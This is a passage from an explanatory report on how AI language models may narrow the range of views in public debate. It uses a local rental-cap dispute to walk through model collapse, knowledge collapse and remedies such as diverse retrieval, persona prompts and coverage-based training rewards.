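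New human writing can bring the zoning argument back after it disappears. Suppose people write ten of the 100 pages in every round, and 1% of human pages still make the argument. Each round then has about a 10% chance of including at least one new page that makes it.

Real training sets are so large that chance alone threatens only extremely rare views. A consistent bias is more dangerous because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If each generation of models reproduces the zoning argument at 0.8 times the rate of other views, its share falls from 10% to about 1.2% after ten generations.

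#### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of decline in 2023 under the name *model collapse* and published their research in *Nature* in 2024. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, summarises it in two stages. At first, models lose rare content, either because a limited sample misses it or because they learn it imperfectly. Later, their output settles into a narrow range that no longer resembles the original text. Shumailov's team repeatedly retrained a small model, each time on the previous version's output, and gave it a passage about medieval church towers. The ninth version continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

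Collapse is most severe when model output replaces human text in each round of training, but on the web, old and new human writing remains available alongside AI text. Peterson cites research in which adding real data preserved the original range under some conditions, but also an experiment in which even a little synthetic data damaged an image model.

Training on model output isn't always harmful. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) notes that repeated distillation can improve a student model, although it also pushes the model towards a narrower function. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of claims rose across most model families, which also suggests that decline isn't inevitable. But fresh human text can restore the zoning argument only if people still make it. If they write with assistants that never suggest it, new human text may become narrower too.

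#### Would several different models help?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models can slow the decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round of training. They repeated this for ten rounds.

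After every round, the models were tested on how well they predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started poorly and improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average. With a larger model, the best group size rose to 16.

Replacing 10% of the generated text with real Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most and reduced the differences between the groups, but the number of models still had a larger effect than the added human text.

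The experiment supports the idea that different models can correct one another's errors, but all its models were tiny by current standards. A model can also become better at predicting Wikipedia and still lose a rare opinion. Commercial models learn from overlapping text and often give similar answers, so five competing companies may provide much less variety than five models trained on separate data.

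### Knowledge collapse

Peterson asks whether something similar could happen to people, who, unlike models, can choose what they learn from. He defines *knowledge collapse* as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and the information they think is worth seeking.

In his simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose between learning from the full range of knowledge, learning from a cheaper AI version and not learning at all. A bell-shaped curve represents the full range, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. The AI version leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent things people learned.

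People get larger rewards when they bring public knowledge closer to the truth, and they gradually learn which source brings larger rewards. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when both sources cost the same, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The last figure is more than four times the first, though Peterson gives the increase as 3.2 times in the paper's text.

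These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Peterson calls its curve a metaphor. If the AI version leaves out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the centre, the effect is minimal. If people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable, they return to the full range of knowledge and limit the damage. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some rare ideas but doesn't keep shrinking. The simulation also doesn't let people get rare ideas from the AI, whereas Kirsten and colleagues found that real models offered more when someone asked for alternatives.

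Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar raise a different concern in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their economic model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice saves them that effort, so the stock of common knowledge may shrink. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) disputes popular accounts that presented this as proof that collapse is certain. It argues that collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply in response to AI and the advice is more precise than a certain threshold. Otherwise, capable AI and a healthy stock of knowledge can coexist in the same model.

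### The case for convergence

Less variety can improve a debate, such as when residents disagree widely about how many holiday flats the city has licensed and AI answers all give the correct figure. Giving the wrong figures equal space would be false balance.

Some evidence supports such gains. For example, models wrote more reliable code in Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran's programming test. The *Washington Post* experiment suggests that AI answers can give readers more of the shared topics that public debate needs, although it didn't test what readers understood. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of other dialects. They also report that AI help with creative tasks especially benefited less experienced writers.

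None of this shows that similar AI answers leave the public better informed about contested questions. It also matters how people come to agree. Suppose 100 residents independently estimate the number of holiday flats, and each is typically wrong by 500. Some guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel out and the average is typically wrong by only about 50. If they all repeat one chatbot's estimate, no errors cancel out. That estimate is better than the independent average if the chatbot is wrong by 20, but much worse if it is wrong by 500, and then nobody has a different estimate that might reveal the mistake.

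Convergence is therefore most useful where people can check the shared answer and some still do. People can check a fact such as the number of licences, but not a choice between tenants' needs and owners' freedom. The zoning argument is partly a factual claim about what raises rents, and it may be right even though few residents believe it. If AI answers stop mentioning it, fewer people will think to test it.

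## Ways to widen the range of views and what they cost

Researchers have proposed ways to restore missing views at every stage, from the prompt to the text that models draw on. They have mostly judged these methods with automated scores, and few have asked readers whether the answers improved.

### Changing the prompt

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors say increases variety, but most answers stayed very similar. They concluded that more general solutions must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure reveals little about others, and that Jiang and colleagues never tested a change to training. They add that the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no gain in variety.

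They then tested an easier remedy, rewording the request for a metaphor in five ways, with 12 topics, 15 models and 50 answers per combination. One version asked the model to avoid clichés, and the most effective one told it to write as a poet known for startling images. All five raised the average *effective rank*, a measure related to the Vendi score that counts the independent directions in which embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models.

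The ideas changed less than the embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, and the researchers didn't check the quality of the metaphors. The experiment refutes the claim that only training can raise these scores, but it doesn't show that readers would see more ideas.

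*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) takes the opposing view, citing evidence that the narrowing comes from post-training data and that adjustments made when the model answers don't close the gap. Both positions could be right, since a prompt may recover some variety without restoring the base model's range.

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested prompts on 100 contested questions from real people. Seven models answered each question 20 times, and software extracted the opinions and measured how far apart they were. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Giving it a different occupation each time, as in "You are an elementary school teacher", increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simpler methods. Adding a name, age, race and home town reduced variety in three of the models.

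Yao also asked people to compare 42 pairs of answers. They judged the occupation-only answer broader in 38% of the judgments and the more detailed persona's answer broader in 29%, a gap that could be due to chance. Yao didn't include answers without a persona in this small check, so the evidence for the main gain comes from automated scores, which could also reward implausible opinions. The method also requires generating 20 answers per question and then combining them.

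Readers' ratings much more strongly support the prompt by Stray and colleagues that asked for one short paragraph per side. But an instruction that names two sides doesn't help zoning reformers.

Mundada and colleagues found that prompts can also narrow an answer to fit the user. If an assistant's memory includes the fact that a resident lets out a spare flat, its answer might take an owner's view. She may feel well represented but read only her own side.

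### Why asking for several views differs from raising the temperature

Suppose a model supports the cap in 70% of its answers, defends the owners in 28% and blames zoning in 2%. Because it writes each answer independently, a set of five has only about a 10% chance of including the zoning argument. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that changing the temperature doesn't make the answers depend on one another, so all five can still make the same point.

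A higher temperature makes rare choices more likely. If it acted on whole answers, raising it from 1 to 2 would replace each share with its square root and then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. Zoning's share would rise to about 9%, and its chance of appearing in five answers to 39%. In practice, temperature acts on each token, so it also makes nonsense more likely. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At 2.0, much of the text was garbled. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures made simulated survey answers more varied but produced many more invalid ones.

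When a user asks for three different views in one answer, the model already has the first two in its input when it writes the third. Repeating the point about the cap or the owners' income would break the instruction, so the zoning argument is much more likely to appear. A plain request may be enough. Verbalized Sampling asks for several answers and a probability for each, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as just asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

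Developers can also generate many answers and show only a varied selection. The method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* favours sets of answers that are individually probable and have different embeddings. For two answers with similarity *s*, the part of the score that rewards difference is 1 − *s*², which ranges from 0 for identical answers to 1 for unrelated ones. The two sentences about Claude Shannon that differ only in the word "not" have a similarity of 0.94, so they would get 0.12. A selector like this could therefore discard an opposing view as a near copy.

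### Choosing more varied documents

A search system that ranks pages only by relevance may give the model five versions of one story. *Maximal marginal relevance*, a rule that Carbonell and Goldstein published in 1998, trades relevance against redundancy. It adds documents one at a time, each time choosing the document *d* with the highest value of

λ Sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) max Sim(*d*, *s*)

*q* is the question, and Sim measures how similar two texts are. The maximum is the similarity between *d* and the most similar document *s* already chosen. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value penalises repetition more.

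Suppose a search about the rentals cap finds three documents, and λ is 0.5. The housing study is the most relevant, so the system chooses it first. The table shows how the others score in the next round.

| Document | Relevance to the question | Similarity to the housing study | Score in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| City housing study | 0.90 | | already chosen |
| News report about the study | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.025 |
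| Zoning reformer's blog | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.150 |

The blog moves from third place to second. If the model receives only the top two documents, it now gets the zoning argument instead of the news report. The order changes for any λ below about 0.77.

However, varied text doesn't guarantee varied views. In an example about perceptions of corruption from *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), maximal marginal relevance had room for 1,024 tokens of text and covered three of the four views in the available documents. It missed the view that institutions were free of corruption. The researchers trained a small program to predict which document would add a new view. Across four benchmarks, it improved coverage over the best alternative by up to 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure coverage in the chosen documents,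 not in the answers, and training the program requires documents that someone has already sorted by viewpoint.

A developer can also set quotas for how many retrieved documents take each side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added true but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up about 19% of the documents, the answers of all four models tested moved towards the favoured side. The team then added software that selected two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and an instruction to avoid bias. Together, these reduced the answers' lean by 0.106 to 0.350 on a scale from −1 to +1. On a graphics processor, detecting each document's stance took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer.

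Quotas protect against a campaigner who floods the web with pages for one side. But the owners and the zoning reformers both oppose the cap, so two pages from owners could fill the opposing quota and leave out the reformers. Quotas could also create false balance on factual questions and might promote propaganda when one side has little else available. Another model judged the stance of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers found them fairer.

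A system can also search for each view separately. *DIVERGE* (2026) includes a prompt that turns a draft answer written from one viewpoint into a search question. A draft about zoning might lead to the query "do building restrictions raise rents?", which could find pages that a search for "short-term rental cap" would miss. The system still needs a draft that contains the zoning argument.

#### Local languages and AI-written pages

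Searching in the local language could find arguments that English-language sources leave out, though Wright and colleagues' retrieval experiment didn't compare search languages. The risk of one-sided results is greatest where the press isn't free, because Waight and colleagues' results suggest that local-language text there often favours the government. A system could search in both languages and label each claim with the language of its source, but this would require more searches and could introduce translation errors.

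A related experiment changed the language in which a model reasons. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0. More varied output isn't evidence that a model represents the people who speak those languages.

Limiting AI-written pages should stop models from citing text by similar models. Suppose 20% of the pages are AI-written and a detector finds two thirds of them with no false alarms. Removing those pages cuts the AI-written share to about 8%. Real detectors also flag some human writing, and a resident who used a chatbot to tidy up her zoning post might be dropped from the results. Almost all the pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector flagged were outside the most popular websites, so a strict limit would mainly affect small sites. Capping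 the number of such pages per answer would exclude fewer of them than a ban.

### Rewarding coverage during training

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to give several views without being asked. For each question, software compared the views in a model's answer with a reference list and paid a reward:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

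Coverage is again the share of listed views that the answer includes. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that differ from one another. An answer can gain at most another 0.2 for following the required layout. If the reference list has three views on rentals, an answer that covers the cap and the owners scores 1.3 before the layout reward, and adding zoning raises this to 1.8. These totals are approximate because the team gave the rewards in steps. Unlike the preference training that favours popular answers, this reward gives a minority view the same weight as any other on the list.

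The table compares models that were explicitly asked for several views with trained models that weren't. The researchers' own test estimates, from 0 to 100, how strongly an answer supports the reference views. For OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the human raters.

| Model | Own test, several views requested | Own test, after training | OvertonBench, several views requested | OvertonBench, after training |
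|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

The small trained models beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' test but not on OvertonBench, so much of their large gain on the first test may come from learning to write the kind of list that training rewarded. The smaller gains on OvertonBench are better evidence of how the models would do on new questions.

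Without the uniqueness reward, the model raised its coverage during training by writing longer and longer answers. With the reward, answer length levelled off, and the trained models wrote shorter answers than the prompted ones. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage made the views slightly more distinct but lowered one model's score on five-view questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

A language model also wrote the list of reference views, which people then reviewed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups. If the list omits the zoning argument, a model earns no coverage reward for mentioning it. The researchers checked one of their automated judges against human judgments, but they didn't ask holders of minority views whether the answers represented them.

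### Community models and caricature

A team led by Feng introduced *modular pluralism* in 2024. Several models each learn from a different community's text, and another model combines their contributions. Fu and colleagues tested a version with six community models, which matched GPT-5.4's score of 39.2 on their own test and scored 0.389 on OvertonBench. Developers can inspect each community's contribution, but they have to run several models for every question.

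Wu and Bodhwani point out that no way of combining the models can recover the views of a community that has no model. Jo objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. For example, a model of the zoning reformers trained mostly on their angriest posts could turn a technical argument about building permits into contempt for tenants.

Such caricatures are a risk whenever a model speaks for a group, including when a prompt assigns it a persona. Suppose 70% of the city's tenants support a cap, and a model supports it in 60% of its ordinary answers but in 98% when told to answer as a tenant. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but too far, so the gap between its answers and the tenants' real opinion grows from 10 percentage points to 28. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a persona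 should barely change a faithful model's answers to them.

A model can also invent views when asked for variety. A coverage score doesn't penalize this, so Wu and Bodhwani pair it with *validity*, the share of the model's views that people hold or regard as defensible. An answer with six views on rentals, only three of them valid, could have a coverage of 100% and a validity of 50%.

### Protecting the worst-served group

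To keep rewards from averaging away minority preferences, Chakraborty and colleagues train the model for whichever group it serves worst. To compare this with ordinary training, suppose the three groups in the city rate two answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Cap supporters (55%) | Owners' side (35%) | Zoning reformers (10%) | Weighted average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers two views | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
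| Covers three views | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Training on the average favours the two-view answer. The worst-group rule favours the three-view answer, at a small cost to most readers.

The rule only protects groups that developers have identified, and it makes a group's size irrelevant. If 0.1% of residents would accept only an answer that called every owner a criminal, the rule would push the model towards that answer whenever they were the least satisfied group. Developers would need to check that a group's views are reasonable before counting it. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that raising the worst-served group's satisfaction doesn't necessarily preserve the full range of disagreement, since a bland compromise might leave everyone moderately happy.

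### Matching the spread of opinion

The Llama model that Jo trained on Americans' survey answers has only one billion parameters. He measured its errors with the Wasserstein distance, which treats a shift to a neighbouring option, such as from "top priority" to "important", as a smaller error than a shift to "should not be done". Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced it to 0.17. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most likely, so it can't correct a model that ranks the options wrongly.

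Jo also trained versions of the model on single topics, and almost every version improved on the other topics too. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped a lot with questions about trust in institutions, probably because opinions on these subjects are related. It is less clear that such training would help with a local dispute whose sides don't match national political divisions.

The survey-trained model also did worse on most of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports. Training on short answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved general knowledge, but the model cut off about a third of its stories and often told the start of a joke without the punchline.

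Jo saw no clear change in how the survey-trained model answered open questions, including one about the death penalty. This may be the most important result for people who read chatbot answers. The model had learned to choose letters such as A or B in the right proportions, which is useful for simulating surveys. Jo checked only eight questions and one small model, but the result is a reason not to assume that better survey scores mean more varied written answers.

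### Changing the supply of sources and models

Collective licensing would let many publishers negotiate with AI companies together, as most of Denmark's do. A small local paper could then get a licence without hiring its own lawyers. If the group divides the money by citation, an outlet with 0.1% of the citations would get £10,000 of every £10 million, and the outlets that dominated IPPR's audit would get most of the rest. A minimum payment would help small publishers more but could attract sites that mass-produce text to collect it. Strict membership rules would keep those sites out but might also exclude the zoning reformer, who has a blog and no newsroom. The Danish publishers don't yet have an agreement with OpenAI, so their case can't show whether collective licensing would broaden its answers.

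A label could tell readers which kinds of sources an answer uses, for example "two council reports and one national newspaper; no tenants' or campaign groups". This takes few resources and adds almost nothing to the answer's length. The evidence is discouraging, though, since most people in the Reuters Institute's survey didn't consistently click on sources, and warnings didn't protect people who wrote with biased assistants. A label might work better with a button that fetched the missing kind of source.

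Law professor Michal Shur-Ofry proposes that regulators adopt "multiplicity" as a principle, according to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025). AI products would tell users that other answers exist or let them raise the temperature easily, and users could get second opinions from competing systems. The evidence on temperature makes that suggestion the weakest of the three. A notice is more promising because models often give further answers when people ask, but it should name the missing subject, as in "Some residents blame the zoning rules," so that readers know what to ask about.

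There is better evidence for consulting more than one model. Eight models together covered far more views than any one of them, based on participants' ratings in a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Using different models also slowed the decline in Hodel and West's simulated feedback loop.

A product could consult several models itself and merge their answers, though this would cost more and the merging model might drop the rarest view again. Yao found that how the models interact also matters. Personas that answered separately produced about 46% more categories of opinion than a model without personas, but only 15% more when they could read one another's replies in a group discussion. A system meant to include the zoning argument should therefore collect all the answers before any model reads the others.
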